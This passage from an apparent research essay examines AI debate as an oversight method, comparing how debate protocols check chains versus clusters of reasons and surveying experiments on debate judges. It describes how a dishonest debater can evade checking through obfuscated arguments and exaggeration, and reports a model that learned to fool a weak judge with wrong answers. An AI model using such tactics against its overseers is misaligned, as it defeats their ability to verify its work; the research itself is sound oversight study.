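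It was easier in other respects. The researchers supplied the five considerations, whereas a model judging a policy might respond to something it never mentions. They tested only choices between two options, and do not know whether the training would help models describe other kinds of reasoning. They also leave open whether the models were introspecting, since learning the preferences might simply have taught the models to give matching descriptions.

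Someone can also work out how much weight a model gives each consideration without asking it. Plunkett and colleagues inferred these weights from the model's choices, much as earlier psychologists built formulas that imitated expert judges. In a debate about the drug, Bob could ask a copy of Alice for her verdict with the animal study removed, then with the hospital records removed, and show the judge how far each change moves her answer. This works best when each consideration affects the verdict independently and Bob can ask about many variations.

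But an accurate report of the weight someone gives to a piece of evidence is not a reason to accept that weight. If Alice says that she gives the small trial six times as much weight as the animal study, the judge learns how she weighs the evidence but not whether six is the right number. The two parents who disagreed about the promise and the lawn had the same problem.

### Showing that a weight is wrong

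The judge may not need to know the right weights if someone can always explain what is wrong with bad ones. Abram Demski defends debate on roughly this basis in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. He starts from Stuart Armstrong's conjecture that if an outcome would be terrible by a person's own values, someone could explain why to that person. Demski extends this to arguments. On his view, every bad argument or objection has a defeater, which is an explanation of what is wrong with it. He admits that Armstrong's conjecture is not clearly true or false.

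In Demski's version of debate, the judge assesses each new statement as if nobody will refute it. A debater who appears to decisively defeat the previous argument gains one point, and the other debater loses two. Conceding or saying something unconvincing scores nothing. In his example, one AI system advises the user to spend $100 on a kitten. The other objects that the user may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests buying doughnuts for colleagues instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. The second then concedes.

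These rules suit a cluster of reasons better than a rule under which one refuted point loses the debate. Bob scores nothing for discrediting the hospital records, because Alice's case for the drug remains strong without them. If he produces the large trial that reverses the conclusion, he gains a point and she loses two. The judge still has to weigh the evidence to tell a decisive objection from a minor one.

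Shah at first argued that Demski's assumptions imply the weak version of factored cognition, so the defence was not really independent of it. He later conceded that they do not, because being able to expose manipulative arguments does not guarantee that every correct answer has a tree of checkable steps behind it. Demski conceded in turn that the new scoring system helped only under rather strange assumptions. If debaters can find a convincing objection to every argument, good or bad, the game does not separate honest players from dishonest ones. Demski still hoped that convincing objections to honest arguments would be harder to find.

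How well debate works for clusters depends mainly on whether a bad weight can always be refuted by an argument that the judge can understand. Suppose Alice relies heavily on the animal study and Bob knows that such studies are poor guides to human deaths. If he can show that only 5 of 100 similar drugs that helped animals went on to save patients, the judge can check the record and reduce the weight. But if his knowledge is a pattern that he absorbed from thousands of cases and can't reconstruct, he can only say that Alice's weight seems too high. She can reply that his seems too low, and a judge without his experience can't tell who is right.

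## Which arguments a debate can check cheaply

A long chain of reasoning is much harder to check by debate than a cluster, though people may find the chain easier to follow. A debate follows only one path through an argument. If a single false step anywhere can ruin the conclusion, that path will probably miss it unless one of the debaters knows where it is. If the conclusion can be false only when many of the supporting claims are false, even a random path has a good chance of reaching a false one.

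### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate relies on the honest side to show the judge the mistake. In 2020 experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano found that the honest side often could not do this, even when both sides knew the conclusion was false. They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number has smaller factors, but nobody has published them.

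Suppose a dishonest debater argues that RSA-2048 is prime by claiming that it has no prime factor below some value X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows from a primality test that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without knowing something about the factors. Dividing the numbers into more ranges makes the false claim harder to find. With 1,000 ranges, at most two contain a factor, so a random pick has at most a 1 in 500 chance of finding a false claim.

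The honest debater's argument includes a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater can reply that some step in that proof must be wrong, without saying which. If the judge checks a single step, it will be correct if it comes from the honest argument, and almost always correct even if it comes from the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would defeat a debate, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof would be easy to find, while factors are hard to find. They were more worried by their physics problems. They could produce a misleading argument of this kind for every question they were studying, and saw no feature that reliably distinguished it from an honest one. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would probably expose a flaw. It would do so in an argument with few steps, or in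 a larger one whose conclusion is wrong only if many of its claims are wrong. It probably wouldn't in a long chain, where a single wrong step among many can make the conclusion wrong.

### Writing the whole argument out

One response, proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to have one debater write out every step of an argument at a level that people can check. The other debater points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater needs little more computing power than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument.

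Bob can always find the flaw here because he can read every step and each is simple enough to check. But the full argument may be far too long to write. An AI system might solve a problem in 1,000 steps, each relying on a shortcut it learned in training. If each shortcut takes 1,000 steps to justify to a person, Alice has to write a million steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about this work, considers an argument as long as the model's entire training data.

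Alice could avoid most of this work by explaining only the shortcut that Bob disputes. But this makes obfuscated arguments possible again, because Alice can rely on shortcuts that neither debater can verify. The 2024 post explores a way for Bob to expose this. He could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. He knows the answer, and if the copy does not, Alice's claims about RSA-2048 were probably guesses. This works only if Bob can invent problems that Alice cannot tell from real ones, and the post gives an example where inventing them is too hard.

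Doubly-efficient debate also allows for disagreement among human judges. In one example, a researcher wants a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if roughly three quarters of them find one.

Small errors in such predictions can add up over a long argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that if no prediction is off by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer moves by less than some limit of K points. For a chain of 100 nearly certain steps, K is close to 100. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the method saves effort only when K is small compared with the square root of the argument's length. With the constants in the published protocol, judges would have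 to assess the disputed step millions of times even when K is 1.

### Putting a probability on each claim

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which Bob does not have to find the flaw. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, as before, but Bob now estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice picks a sub-claim where she thinks his estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim, and a human judge settles the last one. The further off Bob's estimate was, the more reward Alice gets, provided she named the right direction.

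This defeats the argument about RSA-2048. Bob says that each of the 1,000 ranges has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a factor. Alice knows no better than he does where the factors are, so she will almost certainly pick an empty range and earn almost nothing, because his estimate there is off by only a thousandth. If she divides that range into 1,000 more, his next estimates can be off by as little as a millionth.

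But Bob can use the same tactic against a correct chain. Suppose Alice correctly claims that 100 steps all hold, and Bob insists that her conclusion is certainly false. He can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each has a 1% chance of being the wrong one. His verdict on the conclusion is completely wrong, but his probability for each step is off by only one percentage point, so Alice can't point to a large error in any step.

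Bob cannot do this when the majority is large. Suppose 400 of 600 studies support a drug, and the drug works if most studies support it. To deny that it works, Bob has to say that at least 100 of the 400 are wrong. Even if he spreads his doubts evenly, he has to give each supporting study a 25% chance of being wrong. Alice can challenge any of those figures and show a large error.

The protocol therefore guarantees an honest Alice a win only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable (rho-stable) if, whenever each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, however the errors are related. For the majority of 400 to 200, ρ is 4, and for the chain of 100 steps it is 100. The first version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei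 Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and are listed as authors on the corrected version from July 2026.

An honest Bob can still, on average, beat a false argument when it is unstable, so the condition limits the protocol's usefulness more than its safety. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues make the same point in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out how a developer might argue that an AI research assistant is safe. They expect the protocol to return no answer, rather than a false one, on a question with no stable argument. They add that the protocol would not be very useful if this happened on a large share of the questions that matter.

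Beth Barnes thought the protocol did not solve the examples she had raised with Christiano. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post introducing the protocol, she wrote that the stability condition ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The corrected definition does not rule out all such arguments, because a short chain has a modest ρ. Barnes also suggested that the honest debaters in the earlier experiments might have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. If so, part of the difficulty came from the debaters turning what they knew into a chain.

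The protocol has other limits. The proof's bound on the computing power Bob needs grows with 2 to the power of 3q, where q is the number of sub-claims in a round. For nine sub-claims, that factor is about 134 million. Bob's winning strategy also depends on how Alice plays. The guarantee covers his average result over many questions, not his result on each one.

### A debate that tests how fragile the argument is

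Li, Xun and Chen also worked with Jonah Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give Bob the option of objecting that Alice's argument is too fragile to check. The debate runs as follows:

1. Everyone agrees on an aggregation rule, a limit on ρ and a number of rounds, d. Alice then answers the main question.
2. Alice splits the question into sub-questions and answers each one. She loses at once if the aggregation rule does not turn those answers into her main answer.
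3. Bob calculates ρ for her argument. If it is above the limit, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-question at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. Alice's answer to it becomes the claim she must defend in the next round.
5. After d rounds, a person answers the last sub-question. Alice wins if her answer matches and loses if it does not.

Here ρ is the fractional block sensitivity of the argument, a measure that complexity theorists were already using. To calculate it, Bob lists every "block", meaning a set of sub-answers that would change the main answer if exactly those sub-answers were wrong. He then gives each sub-answer a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in every block add up to at least 1. The smallest total weight that achieves this is ρ, the same number as in the definition of stability.

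Bob picks each sub-question with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's main answer is false, her wrong sub-answers must form one of the blocks, and each block has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of ρ. Bob therefore picks a wrong sub-answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ. He doesn't need to know which sub-answers are wrong, or anything about drugs or prime numbers, as long as he understands how the argument fits together.

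In a chain of n steps, any single wrong step changes the conclusion, so each step needs a weight of 1 and ρ = n. With 400 studies in favour and 200 against, at least 100 of the 400 must be wrong to change the result, so each supporting study needs a weight of only 1/100 and ρ = 4. If Alice's conclusion is false, checking one random supporting study finds an error at least a quarter of the time. With 50 studies in favour and 49 against, one mistake reverses the result, so ρ = 50.

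The table adds the blood-pressure drug that Alice defended first with a chain of nine steps and then with nine considerations, seven of them favourable. It also shows the case where only five are favourable. The last column uses the definition of stability.

| Alice's argument | Fewest wrong sub-answers that change the conclusion | ρ | Chance that one check exposes a false conclusion | Highest chance of a wrong conclusion if each sub-answer has a 10% chance of being wrong |
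|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of nine steps | 1 | 9 | At least 11% | 90% |
| Seven of nine considerations | 3 | 7/3 | At least 43% | 23% |
| Five of nine considerations | 1 | 5 | At least 20% | 50% |
| 400 of 600 studies | 100 | 4 | At least 25% | 40% |
| 50 of 99 studies | 1 | 50 | At least 2% | 100% |

A cluster is therefore easy to check only when its margin is wide. A majority of 50 to 49 is harder to check than a chain of nine steps.

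The considerations don't have to count equally. Suppose the rule gives one large trial three votes and each of six small studies one vote. Alice says the large trial and four of the small studies favour the drug, so the drug wins by seven votes to two. To change the result, either the large trial or three of those four small studies would have to be wrong. The large trial gets a weight of 1 and each supporting small study a weight of 1/3, so ρ is again 7/3. Bob picks the large trial with probability 3/7 and each of the four small studies with probability 1/7.

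Attacking a chain takes much less work than defending it. If Alice denies the chain's conclusion, she only has to name one false step. Her answer can be wrong only if that step is true, so ρ = 1 and Bob knows exactly which step to check.

### What each extra round costs

Bob's chance of still following a mistake falls by up to a factor of ρ each round. After d rounds, a single debate exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so the number of debates needed grows in proportion to ρ^d.

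Suppose a debate lasts three rounds and Alice splits each claim into nine, so the full argument ends in 729 small claims. For the next table, we assume that every claim has the same kind of support and that the final judgements are always right.

| Support for every claim | ρ³ | Chance that one debate exposes a false answer | Debates needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine sub-claims required | 729 | At least 0.14% | 2,183 |
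| Five of nine | 125 | At least 0.8% | 373 |
| Seven of nine | 12.7 | At least 7.9% | 37 |

For the chain, random debates are worse than no debate, since a judge could check all 729 claims once and be certain. But 37 judgements are enough for the cluster with a good margin. The reduction in judgements grows with the number of sub-claims. Three rounds with 99 sub-claims each produce almost a million final claims, but if about two thirds of the sub-claims support the answer in each round, ρ³ is only about 64.

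When an argument mixes chains and clusters, the overall value is the product of the separate values of ρ. For a murder charge with three required elements, each resting on seven of nine pieces of evidence, that is 3 × 7/3 = 7. One debate would expose a false charge at least one time in seven, even though the full argument has 27 final claims.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other method of this kind can do much better. A checker who wants to be right 95% of the time must ask for at least 0.9 × ρ^d human judgements, even if they see the entire argument and have an honest Bob to help. That means 657 judgements for the chain in the table and 12 for the strongest cluster. The proof assumes that the final claims are all different questions, and that the checker can ask for human judgements but cannot examine how people arrive at them.

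Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) draw a similar distinction in *How to Avoid Debate*, where one AI system proves its result to a weaker verifier without a second debater. Their main protocols work when the result would stay the same even if a small share of the human judgements behind it were wrong, because the verifier can then check a random sample. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the verifier may have to check them all. To make such results less sensitive to errors, they suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with occasional errors but not with a mistake most people share.

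Long chains are less of a problem where a computer can check them. In the 2025 prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that important questions fall into two groups, though they call this hope optimistic. Mathematical proofs depend on every step, but debaters could write them in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Scientific conclusions rest on noisy evidence, and debate could handle those. Some arguments belong to neither group. Hanson's case for cryonics, for instance, has ten required steps, so ρ = 10, and no computer can verify that a cryonics company will survive.

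### When the aggregation rule is wrong

These results depend on two large assumptions. The first is that everyone agrees on a simple aggregation rule that gives the true answer whenever the sub-answers are true. The second is that the human judgements at the end are reliable. An honest Alice must also know the right answer to every sub-question she raises.

The first assumption leaves out much of what makes clusters difficult. Suppose Alice and Bob agree to go by the majority of the nine considerations, but the unfavourable trial in older patients was so large that it should outweigh the rest. Then all of Alice's sub-answers are true and ρ is a comfortable 7/3, but her conclusion is false, and Bob won't find a mistake whichever sub-questions he picks.

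Alice could add a tenth claim, that a majority vote is a fair way to weigh this evidence. Her conclusion would then require both the majority and the tenth claim, which raises ρ from 7/3 to 10/3, and Bob would pick the new claim three times in ten. The increase is small, but the new claim is the on-balance premise again. The judge still has to decide whether it is true, and stating it doesn't make that easier.

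If the right weights are tacit, the debaters may have no rule to agree on. They could use equal weights, which did well in the studies Dawes reviewed. The debate would then show what an equal-weight rule implies, and its answer would be only as accurate as that rule.

If one careless laboratory produced three of Alice's seven favourable findings, all three may be false together. The calculation of ρ already accounts for this because it covers every possible combination of errors. It does not account for overlap among true findings, such as three that come from the same patients and are mistakenly counted as three separate findings.

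Double counting can even make a weak argument pass the fragility test. A majority of 50 studies to 49 has ρ = 50. If each of the 50 favourable studies reports two findings, and Alice persuades everyone to count findings instead of studies, she has 100 in favour and 49 against. At least 26 of the 100 would now have to be wrong to change the result, so ρ falls below 4 even though she has no new studies. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether people can tell when pieces of evidence are independent, for example whether a judge who sees three pieces could do so accurately.

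A list Alice has selected raises the same difficulty. Suppose she presents eight favourable considerations from a pool of 100 that mostly count against her. All eight may be true, and a unanimous list of eight has a ρ of only 2. The majority rule works for "all published trials of this drug" but not for "whatever Alice mentions". She could claim that her list is complete, but that amounts to a long chain of claims, one for each source she might have left out. Bob can easily refute it if he knows of a missing study. If he only suspects that there is one, he cannot identify it, like the debater who knows that RSA-2048 has factors but cannot name them.

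### Mistaken judges and close calls

The proof assumes the final human judgement is correct. Suppose instead that judges reject 5% of true claims and accept 5% of false ones. An honest Alice would then lose 5% of her debates. In the three-round debate where seven of nine sub-claims support each claim, a dishonest Alice would lose at least 12%, so repeated debates could still distinguish her from an honest one. In the three-round chain, she might lose only 5.1%, and nobody is likely to know a judge's error rate precisely enough to notice that difference.

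Shared biases are worse than random mistakes. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the prover-estimator post, asked what would happen if people always rated pleasant-sounding claims as more probable. Alice writes the sub-claims and could word them to exploit that bias. Geoffrey Irving replied that this was a big issue. If people are systematically wrong about the sub-claims, they can reach the wrong answer even after checking every one.

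An honest debater also can't win under the protocol by accurately reporting a close call. Suppose the limit on ρ is 4, and five of nine equally important considerations favour the drug. If Alice reports this accurately, her argument has ρ = 5 and she loses, even though her answer is right. She could win only by finding a sturdier argument for the same answer, which may not exist.

She would do better by exaggerating. If she claims that six considerations favour the drug, ρ falls to 3 and she passes the test. One of the six claims is false, but Bob picks it only one time in six, so she wins a one-round debate five times out of six. She could also defend the wrong answer by claiming that six considerations count against it. Two of those claims would be false, but she would still win two times out of three.

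Repeating the debate removes most of this advantage. Over 20 debates, the exaggerated case for the right answer has a 2.6% chance of surviving every check, and the case for the wrong answer has a 0.03% chance. But the accurate case for the right answer still fails the fragility test every time. When Alice loses for that reason, the judge should conclude that her argument is too fragile for the debate to check, not that the drug doesn't work.

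## What experiments on debate and decomposition have tested

In theory, a cluster of reasons that favours one answer by a wide margin takes less effort to check by debate than a long chain of reasoning, provided everyone agrees on how to weigh the evidence. Experiments can show whether real judges weigh evidence well only if the questions require weighing. In many experiments, a single passage or fact settles the answer and the judge only has to recognise it, so how researchers chose their questions matters as much as the scores.

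### Film reviews, one step at a time

In 2020 Ought tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can jointly tell true claims from false ones. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. At least four people then judged each step without seeing the other steps, and Ought accepted the claim only if every step passed.

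| What each judge saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| One step of a fuller argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

Only one of the 11 accepted claims in the last row was false, but the results depended heavily on the pass marks, which Ought chose separately for each row after seeing the data. Under one alternative setting, 40% of the accepted claims were false.

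Ought's rule treats every argument as a chain, even when the subclaims are separate reasons. As steps are added, the rule quickly becomes more likely to reject a true claim. The fuller arguments had about four steps each. If judges pass a sound step 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will accept an argument with four sound steps only 41% of the time.

Ought also looked at why 12 true claims had failed under one setting. The experts' own mistakes contributed to eight of the failures. In six, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, one film review gave a favourable impression through a whole paragraph, but not in any single sentence. The paragraph described how the heroine puts up with an old racist, a driver belching smoke and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book.

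Scattered evidence also made false claims hard to refute. One expert claimed that a film was about high-school activists and quoted the reviewer calling the characters "kids" and "brats". Details throughout the review showed that they were older, but the opposing expert could not fit those details into a short quotation. Ought expected such claims to be easier to refute with larger arguments, but had not tested this.

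### Physics puzzles that need an explanation

A year earlier, a team at OpenAI had run debates between people about puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One puzzle asks whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. Barnes and colleagues looked for questions with no decisive argument, where the debaters would have to combine several lines of reasoning.

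Another of their criteria excluded many clusters, although they seemed to be searching for them. The debaters had to know the answer from understanding the problem, not from observational evidence alone. A question about slinky springs failed this test because neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily explain the toy's behavior, even though videos show it clearly. Barnes and colleagues did not expect debate to work when a debater has evidence for an answer but cannot explain it.

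Many good clusters support a conclusion without explaining it. Doctors can learn from several trials that a drug saves lives before anyone knows how it works. In a physics puzzle, by contrast, each strand of reasoning is usually a short derivation. Barnes and Christiano later found that honest arguments about physics grew long and fragile, but their questions had been selected to need an explanation. Debates about trial results might have gone differently.

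The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They first planned to compare judges' accuracy with and without a debate, but dropped that plan partly because a fixed target was quicker to measure. Their early free-form debates did not work reliably, even when able and motivated judges spent about an hour on each.

### Stories the judge has not read

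Much of the research that followed used reading comprehension tasks. In the usual setup, as Julian Michael describes it in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge has not, but the debaters can show the judge quotations certified as genuine. Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time.

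Short debates did not help judges in experiments from 2022. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy, and in 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found the same with AI debaters. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Michael then reported that training models to win these debates made judges more accurate (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024).

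Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage themselves. This suggests that some of the benefit came from debaters finding evidence for the judge. Later experiments on mathematics, coding and logic, where nothing was hidden from the judge, found smaller gains.

The format also works better for questions that one passage can settle, because a quotation is the only evidence a judge can trust. A debater whose case rests on the tone of the whole story has no such passage to quote, and so has the same difficulty as Ought's expert with the favourable review.

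### Contested claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used questions closer to those people argue about in real life. They chose 121 claims about COVID-19 and recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical views of the disease. Each judge said whether a claim was true, took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and then answered again. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

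Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy under consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Final accuracy was about 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy among judges with mainstream views, and about 5 points higher among sceptics, though the sceptics' difference could be due to chance.

Judges in consultancy went wrong mostly by following the consultant. The reported figures imply that judges gave the right answer in about 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for it, but in only 37% when the consultant argued against it. A debate always includes someone arguing for the right answer, so a judge is less likely to go wrong just by believing what they hear. This gives debate an advantage over a single unreliable adviser, but it does not show that judges can weigh evidence.

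The comparison also favoured debate. Everyone who judged debates had already judged consultancies, so they had more practice, and Rahman and colleagues had picked these 51 people from the original 68 for their thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. The rise from 63.2% to 70.1% is less open to these objections because it compares the same judges before and after a debate.

The claims differed in the evidence needed to judge them. One was that talking can produce droplets that stay in the air for eight to 14 minutes, which a single good measurement could settle. Another was that hydroxychloroquine consistently improves the prognosis of hospital patients, which requires weighing several trials. A third was that undetected transmission plays only a minor part in the spread of the disease, which requires several kinds of evidence. The main results are broken down by judges' beliefs and confidence,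 but not by type of claim.

Judges could also often have picked the right answer without weighing the findings, by noticing that one side relied on journals and the other on dubious websites. The researchers gave the debaters reliable sources that supported the true version of each claim and misinformation that supported the false one. The judges had no access to these sources, but they saw the debaters cite them.

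### Unfamiliar facts

In a larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on scientific and technical topics that most people know little about. They had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over each pair. For one pair, the judge had to decide whether the Frontier supercomputer, unveiled in 2022, was the first public machine to perform a billion billion calculations per second or belonged to a slower class.

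The study included 507 people, divided among several kinds of debate and consultancy. The table shows results for people who judged an ordinary debate alone and for AI judges that the researchers had not told to hold any particular belief.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
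| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the AI judges, only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma-3-4B's decline were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The stronger AI judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had little to add and could lead them to abandon correct answers.

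The human result is weaker than it looks. Judges in the debate group began below 50%, so choosing at random after the debate would have raised their score by almost nine points. The consultancy group went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The percentages fit groups of about 92 and 80 people, small enough that chance could easily produce the nine-point gap between their final scores.

Carro and colleagues also tried combining judges. When they counted votes within small groups of people, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Votes weighted by confidence reached 65.3%. But individual judges in the pooled data already averaged about 61% after the debate, so most of the improvement didn't come from combining their votes.

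With AI judges, the make-up of the panel mattered more than its size. Discussion after the debate raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven varied judges, but accuracy fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%, in panels of seven copies of one model. Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. But the judges in the varied panels also had different instructions about their age, politics and other characteristics, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference.

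Carro and colleagues describe their questions as "structurally simple". The questions are hard because their content is unfamiliar, and one fact usually settles them. The researchers chose them over politically divisive subjects, on which people hold stronger opinions, because those subjects often have no agreed answer against which to score a judge. The results are therefore good evidence about whether a debate can correct a factual mistake, but poor evidence about whether judges can weigh a cluster of reasons.

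### Programs, puzzles and mathematics

Other experiments in 2026 used tasks whose answers a computer can check. Elasky and colleagues gave AI systems 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. One copy of a model proposed a solution, another copy said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The score averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones.

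| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions but remained significant. In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage and the judge often just reported that the debaters disagreed. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later account by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal that adds mathematics problems, puts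 more emphasis on the judge being capable enough.

A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further exchanges made no measurable difference. That makes sense for these tasks because a program is wrong if it fails on one valid input, so a critic who finds such an input has a decisive objection that the judge can test. The judge doesn't have to weigh that failure against the program's successes. With a cluster of reasons, whose weights are often in dispute, later replies may matter more. Elasky and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether their results carry over to subjects where answers are harder to verify, such as creative writing and the design of scientific experiments.

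Most of these experiments test debates between models that were not trained to win them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model, which was its original purpose. They rewarded a Gemini 2.5 model when its solutions to competition mathematics problems satisfied a weaker judge. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the solution, and the model gradually learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. In the debate condition, the same model also learned to criticise solutions.

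Debate raised the model's best accuracy on new problems from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to debate's stabilizing effect later in training. The judge remained about as reliable as before and the model stayed close to its best performance, whereas both got worse without debate. This stability matters because developers could not tell when to stop training if a task had no known answers.

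The improvement depended on keeping critiques short. In early trials without a word limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards longer text. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by another group, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with unfounded objections.

Kenton and colleagues tested limits of up to 150 words and acknowledged that a short critique leaves little room for nuance. A critic can easily identify one wrong line of algebra in 150 words, but a critic who needed nine considerations would have about 17 words for each and none left to explain their relative importance. A word limit that makes training stable on mathematics could therefore put cluster thinking at a disadvantage.

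### The same evidence, read whole or in pieces

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) came closest to isolating the effect of breaking evidence up. The researchers gave every procedure the same short packet of evidence for each of 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Each packet mixed relevant passages with passages about other claims.

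In the simplest procedure, a small AI model read the whole packet and gave a verdict. In another, the same model did this five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and the majority decided. The third procedure, which the researchers call a Tribunal, divided the task. One copy of the model quoted evidence about the claim and another looked for evidence against it. An auditor then assessed each quotation without being told which side it was meant to help, and a computer program applied a fixed rule to the results. If the accepted quotations all supported the claim, or all contradicted it, that was the verdict. If they were mixed, the program could return "conflicting evidence". If the auditor accepted none, the program gave no verdict, which counted as "not enough information".

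| Correct verdict | Claims | One reading | Vote of five | Tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 105 | 72 | 74 | 69 |
| Refuted | 105 | 74 | 83 | 61 |
| Not enough information | 45 | 33 | 33 | 34 |
| Conflicting evidence | 45 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 300 | 186 | 196 | 164 |

The single reading got 22 more claims right than the Tribunal. Seven of these were cases of conflicting evidence, a category in which the Tribunal was never right. It missed most of the others because it gave no verdict. This happened on 132 claims, 63 of which the single reading had gotten right.

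When the Tribunal did reach a verdict, it was slightly more reliable than the single reading. It got 130 of the 166 claims it decided right, while the single reading got 121 of the same claims right. Using the Tribunal's verdict where there was one, and the single reading's otherwise, gave 195 correct answers. That was about as many as the vote of five, for a similar amount of computing. Checking pieces separately therefore helped to catch errors, but worked badly as the only way to reach a verdict.

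This is some evidence that splitting up a question can lose what a reader gets from the whole, but it is not a direct test of cluster thinking. A fixed rule combined the accepted quotations and could not let five strong findings outweigh one weak one. Also, when the correct label was "conflicting evidence", a judge who noticed the conflict, weighed both sides and chose the stronger one would be marked wrong.

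Reading everything together is not enough either. In the single reading, the model recognised only seven of the 45 conflicts, and a larger model from the same family recognised one. The order of the passages also mattered. The single reading and the vote differed only in the order of the passages and the number of readings, yet correctness changed on 8% of claims.

### Separating chains from clusters

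Judges in these experiments don't forecast events, choose policies or assess the quality of research. No experiment keeps the question the same while varying whether the argument for its answer is a chain or a cluster. So when debate does better on programs than on contested claims, we can't tell whether the structure of the argument is the reason, because the tasks also differ in subject, difficulty and how much the judge already knows.

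The main reason is that researchers need to know the right answer to score the judge. They can get one from mathematics, code or published facts. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou also used tasks with verifiable answers to train AI systems to play the prover-estimator game. Kenton and colleagues say debate is most needed for tasks without such answers, including open-ended research and choices between competing values.

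Invented cases would avoid the problem. For example, the question could always be whether a fictional drug saves lives, with a computer picking the true answer at random before generating the evidence. Judges could not know the answer in advance, and the experimenters could give the same question either kind of support.

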